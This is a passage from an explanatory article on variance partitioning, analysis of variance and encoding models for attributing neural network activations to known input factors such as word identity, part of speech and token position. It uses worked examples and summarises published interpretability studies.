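# Attributing neural network representations to known factors with variance partitioning

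## What does it mean to attribute a representation to known factors?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers. Researchers usually know a good deal about the inputs they feed in, such as that a sentence contains the word *walk* and that *walk* is a verb there, or that a picture shows a red square. Attributing the network's internal activity to known factors means measuring how much of the variation in its activations is associated with each of these properties. The tools for this, most of which are older than modern AI, come from agricultural field trials, regression analysis and brain imaging.

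In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with the word *walk*. Suppose a language model has one component for *walk* in general and another for verbs in general. Do these two components fully determine its internal state for *walk* used as a verb, or does the combination add something of its own? The model's output is a poor guide because, as Houghton and colleagues point out, a learner that only stores examples can make predictions that look as if it had learned an abstraction. They therefore examine the internal state itself.

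### A layer as a table

A representation is the vector of activations that a network produces for one input at one layer. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes separate activations for each, so its representations are also specific to a token position. Recording the activation of every unit in the chosen layer, at the chosen position if there is one, gives a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Each row is the representation of one input. *Representational models* (Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, 2017) arranges brain recordings in the same way, with experimental conditions as rows and neurons, electrodes or small volumes of brain tissue as columns.

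A factor is a known property of the input, such as part of speech, and a level is one of its values, such as noun. Word identity is a factor too, with *walk* as one of its levels. Here is an invented layer with two units and four inputs:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *walk*, noun | 7 | 3 |
| *walk*, verb | 7 | 1 |
| *play*, noun | 1 | 3 |
| *play*, verb | 1 | 1 |

The mean of the four rows is (4, 2). Every row differs from the mean by 3 in unit 1 and by 1 in unit 2, so its squared distance from the mean is 9 + 1 = 10. The total squared deviation of the four rows is therefore 40, and dividing by the number of rows gives a total variance of 10.

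Now predict each row from its part of speech alone. The nouns average (4, 3) and the verbs (4, 1), so those are the best available guesses. They get unit 2 exactly right and miss unit 1 by 3 every time, for a squared error of 36 in all. The share of variance that a factor accounts for is the part of the total that the prediction removes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

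where $x_i$ is the representation of input $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ the prediction for it and $\bar{x}$ the mean representation. For part of speech this comes to 1 − 36/40, or 10%. The same calculation for word identity gives 90%.

With real data, a factor with many levels and few inputs per level will seem to account for some variance even if the network ignores it, because each level's mean fits some of the noise. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) therefore fits the regression on one set of inputs and computes R² on another.

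Regression needs numeric inputs, so labels like "noun" are one-hot coded. Each level gets its own column, which holds a 1 for inputs at that level and a 0 for all others. Coding noun as 1, verb as 2 and adjective as 3 in a single column would impose an order and a spacing that parts of speech don't have. With one-hot coding, a linear regression learns one weight vector per column. Since a noun has a 1 only in the noun column, the prediction for every noun is the noun vector, and the vector that minimizes the total squared error is the mean of the nouns' activations. Regressing activations on one-hot labels is therefore equivalent to comparing the mean activations of the levels.

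With two factors, we place the two sets of columns side by side, and the prediction becomes the overall mean plus a word vector plus a part-of-speech vector. In the invented layer, this sum reproduces every row exactly. In trained networks, it leaves a remainder, partly because two sentences with *walk* as a verb differ in other ways, and partly because some combinations of word and part of speech have an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. A two-way analysis of variance separates this second part, called the interaction, from the rest of the remainder.

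The shares of 10% and 90% add up to 100% here because each word occurs equally often as a noun and as a verb. Statisticians call a set of inputs a balanced design when every combination of levels occurs equally often. In such a set the factors are uncorrelated, so knowing the word doesn't help predict the part of speech. If we delete *walk* as a noun and *play* as a verb, either label alone predicts both remaining rows perfectly, so each factor has an R² of 100% even though the network hasn't changed.

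Ordinary text is close to that second situation, since many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech, so researchers often construct their inputs instead. Houghton and colleagues created an artificial language of 60 word forms and 4 classes in which each form occurs 24 times in each class, always in a different context. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts with three slots for months. For example, a conference runs from January to March, and the model has to supply the month that ends an equally long period starting in May. Filling the slots independently gives 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations.

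### Encoding models and decoding probes

All the regressions so far are encoding models, which predict activations from labels. A decoding probe instead predicts the label from the activations. The two can differ greatly as measures of how strongly a network represents something, although most people's first instinct is to treat them as interchangeable.

If the difference between nouns and verbs in unit 2 of the invented layer were smaller, with nouns at 2.3 and verbs at 1.7, part of speech would account for just under 1% of the variance (0.09/9.09). A probe that checks whether unit 2 is above 2 would still classify every input correctly. Probe accuracy depends on the gap between levels relative to the spread along one well-chosen direction, while the share of variance depends on the gap relative to all the variation in the layer.

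The disagreement can also go the other way. If a layer has a single unit whose activation is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, centered on 0.5 for nouns and −0.5 for verbs, then part of speech accounts for 20% of the variance, but the best possible probe is right only 69% of the time.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found the first kind of disagreement in wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers. A linear probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) and the phone, meaning the individual speech sound, with 70.3%, each at its best layer. These scores don't show that the model represents the speaker more strongly than the phone, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and number of classes. Shen and colleagues then fitted an encoding model with speaker labels, phonetic features, acoustic measurements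 and other features as inputs, and removed one group at a time. The unexplained variance rose more when they removed either the phonetic or the acoustic features than when they removed the speaker labels.

In a version of the model fine-tuned to recognize speakers, the split was wider. Probes could still recover phones from the top layers with non-trivial accuracy, but phonetic features contributed almost nothing to predicting those layers' activations.

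The ranking of phonetics over speaker deserves some caution because a feature group can account for more variance simply by having more dimensions. When Shen and colleagues compressed their word-meaning features from 100 dimensions to 25, the group's contribution fell to about 57% of its original value on average. They put more trust in comparisons of the same feature group across models. The finding that phonetics nearly disappears after fine-tuning rests on such a comparison.

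### Where the tools come from

Ronald Fisher invented analysis of variance at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station that had appointed him in 1919 to make sense of a huge body of data from its long-running field experiments (Webster and Lark, 2018, *Analysis of variance in soil research*). *Studies in crop variation. II. The manurial response of different potato varieties* (Fisher and Mackenzie, 1923) addressed one early problem, whether potato varieties differ in their response to manures. *The Basic Theorems of Analysis of Variance* (Rayner, 1947) describes Fisher's theoretical discussion in 1923 as tentative and his treatment in the book *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (Fisher, 1925) as assured. The book analyzes a trial of 12 potato varieties under 3 fertilizer dressings, with 108 yields in all. Varieties accounted for 43.638 of the total squared deviation of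 71.699, or 61%, and dressings for about half of 1%. Fisher also checked for an "interaction of causes", meaning that a dressing helps some varieties more than others, and found no sign of one. The same arithmetic applies when words replace varieties, parts of speech replace dressings and activations replace yields, except that it is repeated for each unit and the results are summed.

Fisher could plant every variety under every dressing, but observational data contain only the combinations that happened to occur, and their predictors are usually correlated. *Commonality analysis* splits the R² of a regression into what each predictor contributes uniquely and what several predictors share. A predictor's unique variance is the drop in R² when we remove it from the full model. In the two-row table above, which contains only *walk* as a verb and *play* as a noun, both factors have a unique variance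 of zero, and all the explained variance is shared. *Commonality Analysis* (2001) dates the method to the late 1960s. Researchers who compare brain recordings with neural networks later adopted the idea under the name variance partitioning, and *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 paper by de Heer and colleagues for it.

Neuroscientists came to the same regressions through functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in thousands of small volumes of brain called voxels. *Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (2011) describes linear decoding as the most popular way to analyze these data and voxel-by-voxel encoding models as the more recent development. In an early result described by Miyawaki (2008), Kay and colleagues used a model that predicts fMRI activity for any image to identify which of many candidate images a person was looking at. Encoding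 models connect directly to Fisher's work, since they include regressions of brain activity on categorical labels of the experimental conditions as a special case, as *Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* notes. Representational similarity analysis instead characterizes a representation by the distances between the response patterns to a set of stimuli, as *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) defines it. Because distances don't require matching columns, Kriegeskorte and colleagues could apply the method both to human fMRI and to recordings from single neurons in monkeys, work that *Representational maps in the brain* reviews. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte later showed that encoding models and similarity analysis both draw on the inner products between the rows of the activity table.

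### Why networks suit these tools

In some ways the methods suit artificial networks better than the brains for which neuroscientists adapted them. According to Oota and colleagues, a whole-brain fMRI scan takes one to four seconds, which is far slower than thought. Faster non-invasive techniques locate activity less precisely. In a network, a researcher can measure every unit in every layer exactly, and under fixed conditions the same input gives the same vector. The apparent noise in the table is therefore mostly variation in the inputs that the labels don't cover, such as the rest of the sentence around *walk*.

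Researchers can also easily design a network's inputs. If the network is small, they can easily design its whole training environment too, which they could not do for a child. Houghton and colleagues set the strength of the word, the class and their combination separately in each artificial language, and did 37,800 training runs across the resulting grid.

The largest advantage of working with a network is that a researcher can alter activations mid-computation and see how the output changes. Such a causal test takes a few lines of code. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte leave causal tests outside the scope of their methods, which are purely observational.

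### Present, large and used

The claim "this layer represents part of speech" can mean at least three things, each requiring different evidence. It can mean that the activations differ reliably between nouns and verbs, so a probe beats chance on new inputs. It can mean that part of speech accounts for much of the variance in the activations, which R² measures. Or it can mean that the network uses part of speech, which requires an intervention to show that changing the corresponding part of the activations changes the output.

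Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte reserve the word "representation" for activity that meets the last condition, which is that other brain regions must use the information. Lampinen and colleagues define a representation as a pattern of activity across units and treat its use as a separate question. The looser definition is more practical for networks because researchers can measure a representation before debating its function.

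Lampinen and colleagues also show that the share of variance a feature explains can be a poor measure of how much the network uses it. They trained a small network on strings of 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. By the end of training, the network got both right every time on held-out data, so each feature determined one output. The easy feature nevertheless explained far more of the variance in the last layer before the output. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A researcher who ranked the two features by R² would have wrongly concluded that the network mostly computed the easy feature.

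Arora and colleagues found structure in a model's activations that the model apparently didn't use. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, the activations at the last token of the month prompts contained components that lined up with the difference between each pair of months. The task needs only the difference between the first two. Accuracy fell sharply when Arora and colleagues subtracted that component around layers 15 to 17 of the model's 32, but barely changed when they subtracted either of the other two. They intervened at one position and one layer at a time, and the model can recompute some information later, so this doesn't rule out that the other differences matter elsewhere in the network.

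## How does analysis of variance split a hidden state into parts?

In the invented layer for *walk* and *play*, a word vector plus a part-of-speech vector reproduced every row exactly. Here is a second invented layer where that fails. Each entry is the average hidden state (another name for a representation) over all inputs with that word and that part of speech, or class:

| | Noun | Verb | Average |
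|---|---|---|---|
| *walk* | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | (4, 1) |
| *run* | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Average | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 1.5) |

Statisticians call each combination of levels a cell, the vector in it the cell mean, and the overall average in the bottom right corner the grand mean. Being a verb adds 2 to unit 2 for *walk* and 4 for *run*, so no single verb vector can be right for both words. Analysis of variance deals with this by writing each cell mean as a sum of four vectors:

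$$m_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + g_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the grand mean. The main effect $a_i$ of word $i$ is that word's average minus $\mu$, and the main effect $b_j$ of class $j$ is that class's average minus $\mu$. The interaction $g_{ij}$ is whatever remains.

For *walk*, the main effect is (4, 1) − (2, 1.5) = (2, −0.5). For verbs it is (2, 3) − (2, 1.5) = (0, 1.5). Adding both to the grand mean predicts (4, 2.5) for *walk* as a verb. The actual cell mean is (4, 2), so the interaction is (0, −0.5). Doing the same for every cell gives:

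| Cell | Cell mean − grand mean | Word effect | Class effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *walk*, noun | (2, −1.5) | (2, −0.5) | (0, −1.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| *walk*, verb | (2, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (0, 1.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| *run*, noun | (−2, −1.5) | (−2, 0.5) | (0, −1.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| *run*, verb | (−2, 2.5) | (−2, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Sum of squared lengths | 27 | 17 | 9 | 1 |

Each of the four word effects has squared length 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, so together they contribute 17. The class effects contribute 4 × 2.25 = 9 and the interactions 4 × 0.25 = 1. The total is 27, so word accounts for 63% of the variance between cells, class for 33% and the interaction for 4%.

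An additive model, which has a mean and one vector per factor but no interactions, explains 26/27 of this variance. A saturated model has a separate mean for every cell, so it explains all of it. The difference, 1/27, is the interaction's share. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) makes this comparison to test whether the effects of the task and the current token add together in a hidden state.

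In the first table, the interaction has the same length in all four cells, because with two words and two classes the interactions must cancel along every row and every column. So a nonzero interaction means that the four cells don't fit an additive pattern, but it doesn't show which cell is the exception. We can't conclude that it is *run* as a verb just because the other three cells would fit such a pattern.

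### Why the squared lengths add up

That 17, 9 and 1 sum to exactly 27 follows from how we defined the effects. Take $I$ words and $J$ classes. The word averages themselves average to the grand mean, so the word effects sum to zero, and so do the class effects. The interactions sum to zero along each row. To see this, write $\bar m_{i\cdot}$ for the average of word $i$ and $\bar m_{\cdot j}$ for the average of class $j$:

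$$\sum_j g_{ij} = \sum_j \left( m_{ij} - \bar m_{i\cdot} - \bar m_{\cdot j} + \mu \right) = J\bar m_{i\cdot} - J\bar m_{i\cdot} - J\mu + J\mu = 0$$

The same argument works down each column. Now expand the total:

$$\sum_{i,j} \lVert m_{ij} - \mu \rVert^2 = J\sum_i \lVert a_i \rVert^2 + I\sum_j \lVert b_j \rVert^2 + \sum_{i,j} \lVert g_{ij} \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{i,j}\left( a_i \cdot b_j + a_i \cdot g_{ij} + b_j \cdot g_{ij} \right)$$

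The three kinds of dot product at the end each sum to zero over all cells. The sum of $a_i \cdot b_j$ equals $(\sum_i a_i) \cdot (\sum_j b_j)$, which is zero because both sums are zero. For $a_i \cdot g_{ij}$, we hold the word fixed and sum over classes first, which gives $a_i \cdot \sum_j g_{ij} = 0$. For $b_j \cdot g_{ij}$, we hold the class fixed and sum over words first, which also gives zero.

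The proof counts every cell equally often, as a balanced design guarantees. If cell $(i,j)$ held $n_{ij}$ inputs, we would have to sum $n_{ij}\, a_i \cdot b_j$ instead. In general, that sum does not factor into two zero sums, so the shares would no longer be uniquely defined.

More factors add more terms. For the three month slots in their prompts, Arora and colleagues write each activation as the sum of a mean, three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. Neuroscientists sometimes merge terms. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) split recordings from animals' brains by time, stimulus and decision. They include the interaction of stimulus with time in the stimulus part because they are not interested in a stimulus effect that stays constant over time. Anyone comparing shares across studies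 therefore needs to check what counted as a main effect in each one.

### Size and direction

ASCA is a method for chemical data that combines analysis of variance with principal component analysis. *Statistical validation of megavariate effects in ASCA* describes main effects and interactions as orthogonal, which makes it possible to isolate, for example, the effect of aging from the effect of a drug. "Orthogonal" has the same meaning here as in the proof above. For any single unit, the list of class effects over the four cells, such as (−1.5, 1.5, −1.5, 1.5), has a dot product of zero with the list of interactions, such as (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

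The proof holds even when effects point in the same direction in activation space. In the example, the class effect and the interaction both lie entirely along unit 2, but we can still measure their sizes separately, as 9 and 1, because they vary differently from cell to cell.

Houghton and colleagues measure the size of each component separately from the overlap between directions. Size is the component's fraction of the total squared length. To measure overlap, they project the word effects onto the direction that separates the classes and record the fraction of the effects' squared length that lies along it. In the example, the word effect (2, −0.5) has a squared length of 4.25, of which 0.25 lies along the class direction, so the overlap is 6%. At the deepest layer of six language models, they found an overlap of under 1% between word and part of speech. That is close to orthogonal, but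 still at least 3.9 times the overlap expected between unrelated directions in a space of 768 or more dimensions.

The difference matters when a researcher wants to remove a factor. If we subtract the class effect from each cell of the example, we remove 9 of the 27 and leave the rest unchanged. If we instead delete the class direction, here by setting unit 2 to zero everywhere, we remove 11: the class effect, the whole interaction and a seventeenth of the word effect. Kobak and colleagues allow for such overlaps by fitting the axes for each task variable separately, without forcing the axes of different variables to be at right angles.

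### One observation per cell

So far the table has contained only cell means. The hidden states of individual inputs vary around these means, and with several inputs per cell we can measure this variation as a fifth term, the difference between an input's hidden state and its cell mean. These differences sum to zero within each cell, so in a balanced design the squared lengths of all five terms still add up to the total.

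*ANOVA simultaneous component analysis* (Bertinetto, Engel and Jansen, 2020) works through a simulated chemical reaction with three temperatures, two catalysts and two runs of each combination, recording the yields of two products. Temperature accounts for 75.8% of the variance, the catalyst for 14.5%, their interaction for 0.5% and the scatter between repeated runs for 9.3%. The repeated runs give no evidence of a real interaction. Its sum of squares is 0.09, while noise alone would be expected to produce about 0.5, given how much the repeated runs differ.

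That check requires more than one run per combination. *WE-ASCA*, which adapts the method to unbalanced designs, defines the error term as the observation minus its cell mean. If a cell contains only one observation, that observation equals the mean, so the error is zero. All the noise then ends up in the interaction term, and authors usually call the mixture a residual. In a network, the noise is unlabeled variation in the inputs, so the residual mixes that variation with the interaction.

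### Position and context

The best-known use of the two-way split in language models has exactly this design. Earlier research on how transformers, the architecture behind current language models, keep track of word order had concentrated on the vectors that enter the first layer. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, appear to have been the first to split the hidden states of every layer by position and context:

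$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The positional vector $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average hidden state at position $t$ over all sequences, minus the grand mean. The context vector $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average hidden state over all positions in sequence $c$, minus the grand mean. Song and Zhong used 6,400 text sequences, typically 512 tokens long. They dropped the first token of each because models direct so much attention to it that it distorts the results. Every sequence has every position exactly once, so the design is balanced.

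Each cell also has only one observation. Position 40 of a football report might hold *the* or *goalkeeper*, and neither the average for position 40 nor the average for that report can reflect which. The token's identity therefore goes into the residual, along with any true interaction between position and context. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the residual isn't negligible and contains token-specific information, but leave it for future work.

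The positional vectors have a simple shape. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 768 units per layer, they occupy only about 11 or 12 dimensions. Plotted in two dimensions, they trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, so neighboring positions have similar vectors. Song and Zhong found a similar shape when they fed random tokens to BLOOM, another language model, which suggests that the shape doesn't depend on sensible text. Training data does seem to matter, since the curve was visibly broken in a small transformer they trained only on addition problems.

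The context vectors cluster by document. In GPT-2 on web text, their cosine similarity averaged 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters, where 1 means two vectors have the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

How large is the positional part? Song and Zhong report a "relative norm", which is easy to mistake for a share of variance. It compares the positional component with the full hidden states, but each only along its own strongest direction. In the *walk* and *run* example, the relative norms would be 0.97 for word, 0.70 for class and 0.23 for the interaction, against variance shares of 0.63, 0.33 and 0.04. The relative norms don't add up to 1 and aren't supposed to. With that in mind, these are the averages over layers, first for web text and then for Wikipedia text:

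| Model | How the model receives position | Relative norm of position | Cosine between position and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Vector added to the input | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.05, 0.04 |
| BERT | Vector added to the input | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.05, 0.04 |
| BLOOM | Adjustment to attention in every layer | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.16, 0.15 |
| Llama 2 | Adjustment to attention in every layer | 0.14, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.32 |

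Judging by the second column, the large drop from GPT-2 to Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, may come from how the two models handle position. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token before the first layer. On web text, its relative norm starts at 1.00, is still 0.97 at layer 8 and falls to 0.08 by the final layer. Llama 2 uses position only to compute how strongly tokens attend to each other, so it never adds a position vector to the hidden state, and the relative norm at the input is about 0.04. But Llama 2 is also much larger and was trained on different data, so a comparison of four models can't isolate the cause.

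Song and Zhong describe position and context as having nearly orthogonal directions. I would limit this claim to GPT-2 and BERT, because BLOOM and Llama 2 are both above the value of about 0.1 that Song and Zhong give for random vectors. The low-dimensional curve also looks different in Llama 2, where nearly all of the squared length of the positional vectors lies along a single direction in the early layers after the input.

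The split can also be used to break attention scores into parts. The attention score between two tokens is roughly a product of their hidden states with a learned matrix in between. If we write each hidden state as a positional part plus the rest and multiply out, the score becomes a sum of four terms: position with position, position with the rest, the rest with position, and the rest with the rest. Song and Zhong applied this to induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. The position-with-position term dominated when these heads attended to neighboring tokens, and the rest-with-rest term dominated when they attended to an identical token or to the token to be copied. This is evidence that induction heads find their target by matching content rather than by using a memorized distance.

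*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) later used the same kind of averaging to study how models handle long inputs. It groups everything except the positional vector into one "semantic vector", which therefore includes context, token identity and interaction.

### Nested factors

Word and class are crossed factors because each word occurs in each class. Many other factors are nested. For example, cities are nested in countries because each city lies in only one country. Similarly, if we sort a vocabulary into categories so that each token belongs to exactly one, tokens are nested in categories. There can be no interaction between token and category, since no token appears in more than one category.

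For nested factors, we take averages in stages. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean hidden state of the $n_c$ inputs with token $c$, $m_k$ the mean of the $N_k$ inputs in category $k$, and $\mu$ the grand mean. Then

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2 + \sum_c n_c \lVert \mu_c - m_{k(c)} \rVert^2 + \sum_k N_k \lVert m_k - \mu \rVert^2$$

where $c(i)$ is the token of input $i$ and $k(c)$ the category of token $c$. The terms on the right measure the spread within tokens, between tokens of the same category, and between categories. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a group's own mean sum to zero within that group, however many members it has. A nested split is therefore exact even when some tokens are far more common than others, as they always are in real text.

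We can also force crossed factors into a nested split, but then the inner level includes the interaction. If we group the *walk* and *run* cells by word first, words account for 17 of the 27 and classes within words account for 10, which is the class effect plus the interaction. If we group by class first, classes account for 9 and words within classes account for 18, which is the word effect plus the interaction.

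In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) applied the three-level split to 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Neural collapse occurs in image classifiers when long training draws the representations of all images in a class toward a single point. Language models don't do this, and a common explanation is that their training is unfinished. Abrahao argues that the remaining spread holds information about context.

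Abrahao recorded hidden states at the layer before the last on Wikipedia text, labeled each with the token that came next, and kept tokens that occurred at least 50 times. A clustering algorithm, k-means, then sorted the tokens into 10 categories according to their mean hidden states. A selection of the results:

| Model | Within token | Between tokens of a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
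| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the 14 models, 79 to 91% of the variance lay within tokens. GPT-2 XL was the exception, and Abrahao treats it as a degenerate case because its category means lie almost on a line. Neither model size nor raising the number of tokens from about 500 to about 25,000 made a consistent difference.

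The choice of labels helps explain the within-token share. Each hidden state is labeled with the next token, but the model computes the state before receiving that token, and the same context can often continue in several ways. Grouping by next token therefore puts some very different contexts together and separates some similar ones. Grouping by current token would measure a different relationship and could give quite different shares.

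The share of variance between categories should also be interpreted cautiously, because k-means finds well-separated groups in any elongated cloud of points. Abrahao checked this with random points that had the same covariance as the real token means but no linguistic structure. These points reproduced 57 to 92% of the separation that the real categories showed relative to shuffled ones. But ordinary parts of speech, which don't depend on the hidden states, gave a qualitatively similar division of the variance.

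Abrahao supports the claim that the spread stores information with a proof for categories with two tokens. The model chooses between the two tokens by taking the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector. If the context affects the choice, the dot product must vary, so the hidden states must spread out by a minimum amount. The spread met this minimum in all 286 token pairs tested, although along the relevant direction it was typically 21 times larger than required.

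The proof doesn't establish which part of the spread is responsible. In all 16 combinations of model and categorization, Abrahao found that the spread *between* tokens was larger in categories where context mattered more for choosing among the tokens. The spread *within* tokens showed no such relationship. So there is good evidence that the between-token component stores information, but it accounts for only 4 to 13% of the variance. The claim that the within-token component, which accounts for 79 to 91%, also stores information is mostly an interpretation.

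Applying the same split during training shows how the share of variance between categories changes as a model learns. In the Pythia models, this share jumped within the first 64 training steps, peaked at 15 to 21%, fell to around 6% and then partly recovered in four of six sizes. OLMo-2, a model from a different developer, followed a similar path and met three of the four criteria that Abrahao had set in advance.

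Using shares in these comparisons also avoided a mistake in Abrahao's earlier draft. The draft reported that variation within categories improved 145-fold from the smallest to the largest Pythia model, but its measure depended on the scale of the vectors. A factor of 64 in that figure came from the larger model having longer vectors.

### Subtracting syntax and meaning

If averaging over inputs that share a property isolates that property, then subtracting the average should remove the property. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tried this with whole sentences in DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters.

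Acevedo and colleagues collected about 2,000 short English sentences with 96 different sequences of parts of speech. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same sequence but little else in common. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same sequence to get a syntactic centroid, and the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages to get a semantic centroid. The translations share the sentence's meaning but not its words. They left the sentence itself out of both averages so that removing a centroid wouldn't trivially remove part of the sentence's own vector.

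This borrows the averaging from analysis of variance but not the design. Each meaning comes with essentially one English sentence structure, so the two factors aren't crossed and there is no interaction to estimate. The removal step differs too. Acevedo and colleagues delete the sentence's component along the centroid's direction:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x - \frac{x \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s$$

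They removed each sentence's component along the centroid $s$ instead of subtracting $s$ itself, because subtraction can make sentences look more alike. If a sentence and its paraphrase both have almost no component along $s$, subtracting $s$ from both gives them a new component in common. However, removing the component along $s$ also removes anything else that lies along that direction, as with unit 2 in the *walk* and *run* example.

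Acevedo and colleagues measured the effect by checking whether sentences that are close neighbors in one set have matched partners that are close neighbors in the other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbors always correspond and 0 if they are unrelated. Removing the syntactic centroid strongly reduced the score for sentences with matching syntax, and removing the semantic centroid did the same for paraphrases. Removing the semantic centroids left sentences with matching syntax about as similar as before, but removing the syntactic centroids made paraphrases clearly less similar, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that meaning depends partly on structure, such as which noun comes before the verb, while structure can stay the same when meaning changes.

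A second test complicates this. They trained a linear probe to identify the part-of-speech sequence, and separately checked how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three most similar candidates. These are the scores at the best layer:

| Removed from the sentence | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |

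Here, removing syntax made paraphrases slightly *easier* to find. The same happened in two smaller models, with a rise from 0.55 to 0.64 in Gemma3-12b and from 0.91 to 0.92 in Qwen2-7b. Sentence structure may have been a distraction, because Acevedo and colleagues had asked for paraphrases with a different structure. These are single runs without error estimates, so the smallest differences may be noise. Still, the conclusion that removing syntax damages meaning depends on how one measures meaning, whereas removing meaning left syntax largely intact in both tests.

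Even in the middle layers, the two centroid directions together accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the sentence vectors, measured from the overall mean. Acevedo and colleagues think it more likely that their centroids miss some of the syntax and meaning than that the rest is unrelated to either.

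## Who gets the credit when factors are correlated?

The squared lengths of the effects add up to the total in a balanced design, but ordinary text isn't balanced. Suppose that *walk* is usually a verb and *play* is usually a noun. Suppose also that a unit's activation is the sum of a word part (+1 for *walk*, −1 for *play*) and a class part (+1 for verbs, −1 for nouns). Here are ten inputs:

| Input | Activation | Number of inputs |
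|---|---|---|
| *walk*, verb | 2 | 4 |
| *walk*, noun | 0 | 1 |
| *play*, verb | 0 | 1 |
| *play*, noun | −2 | 4 |

The mean is 0 and the variance is (4 × 4 + 4 × 4)/10 = 3.2. If we know only the word, our best prediction is that word's average, 8/5 = 1.6 for *walk* and −1.6 for *play*. These predictions have a variance of 2.56, so word alone explains 2.56/3.2 = 80% of the variance. By symmetry, class alone also explains 80%. Together they explain 100%, which is less than the 160% we get by adding their separate shares.

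Regression recovers the effects of +1 and −1 exactly for both factors, and the only difficulty is dividing up the variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance, so the 3.2 consists of 1 from word, 1 from class and 1.2 from the tendency of *walk* and verb to occur together. The 1.2 comes from both factors jointly, and methods for assigning credit differ mainly in how they treat it.

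### Three regressions

Variance partitioning fits one regression with factor A, one with factor B and one with both. From the three values of R² we get:

$$\text{unique}(A) = R^2_{AB} - R^2_B \qquad \text{unique}(B) = R^2_{AB} - R^2_A \qquad \text{shared} = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{AB}$$

In the example, each factor has a unique variance of 0.2, and the shared variance is 0.6. The same formulas work when A and B are sets of features.

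The result generalizes to any correlation. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be standardized factors (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation $r$, and let $y = x_1 + x_2$. The variance of $y$ is $2 + 2r$, and each factor alone explains $(1+r)^2/(2+2r) = (1+r)/2$ of it. Each factor's unique part is therefore $1 - (1+r)/2 = (1-r)/2$, and the shared part is $(1+r) - 1 = r$. The ten inputs have $r = 0.6$.

The number of parts grows quickly with the number of feature sets. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* partitions brain activity among three sets (single speech sounds, pairs and triples), which gives seven parts. Five sets would give 31. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* uses five sets but avoids estimating all 31 parts by fitting only six models, one with all five sets and five that each leave one out. These are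 enough to calculate the unique part for each set, and everything else goes into a single "nonunique" remainder.

### Negative shared variance

Now suppose that *walk* is usually a noun and *play* is usually a verb. The unit is the same, but the numbers of inputs in the table change from 4, 1, 1, 4 to 1, 4, 4, 1, and the correlation changes from 0.6 to −0.6. The two effects cancel in eight of the ten inputs, giving an activation of 0, so the variance falls to 0.8. The average activation for *walk* is 0.4, so word alone explains 0.16/0.8 = 20% of the variance, and so does class. Together they still explain 100%, so each unique part is 0.8 and the shared part is 0.2 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.6.

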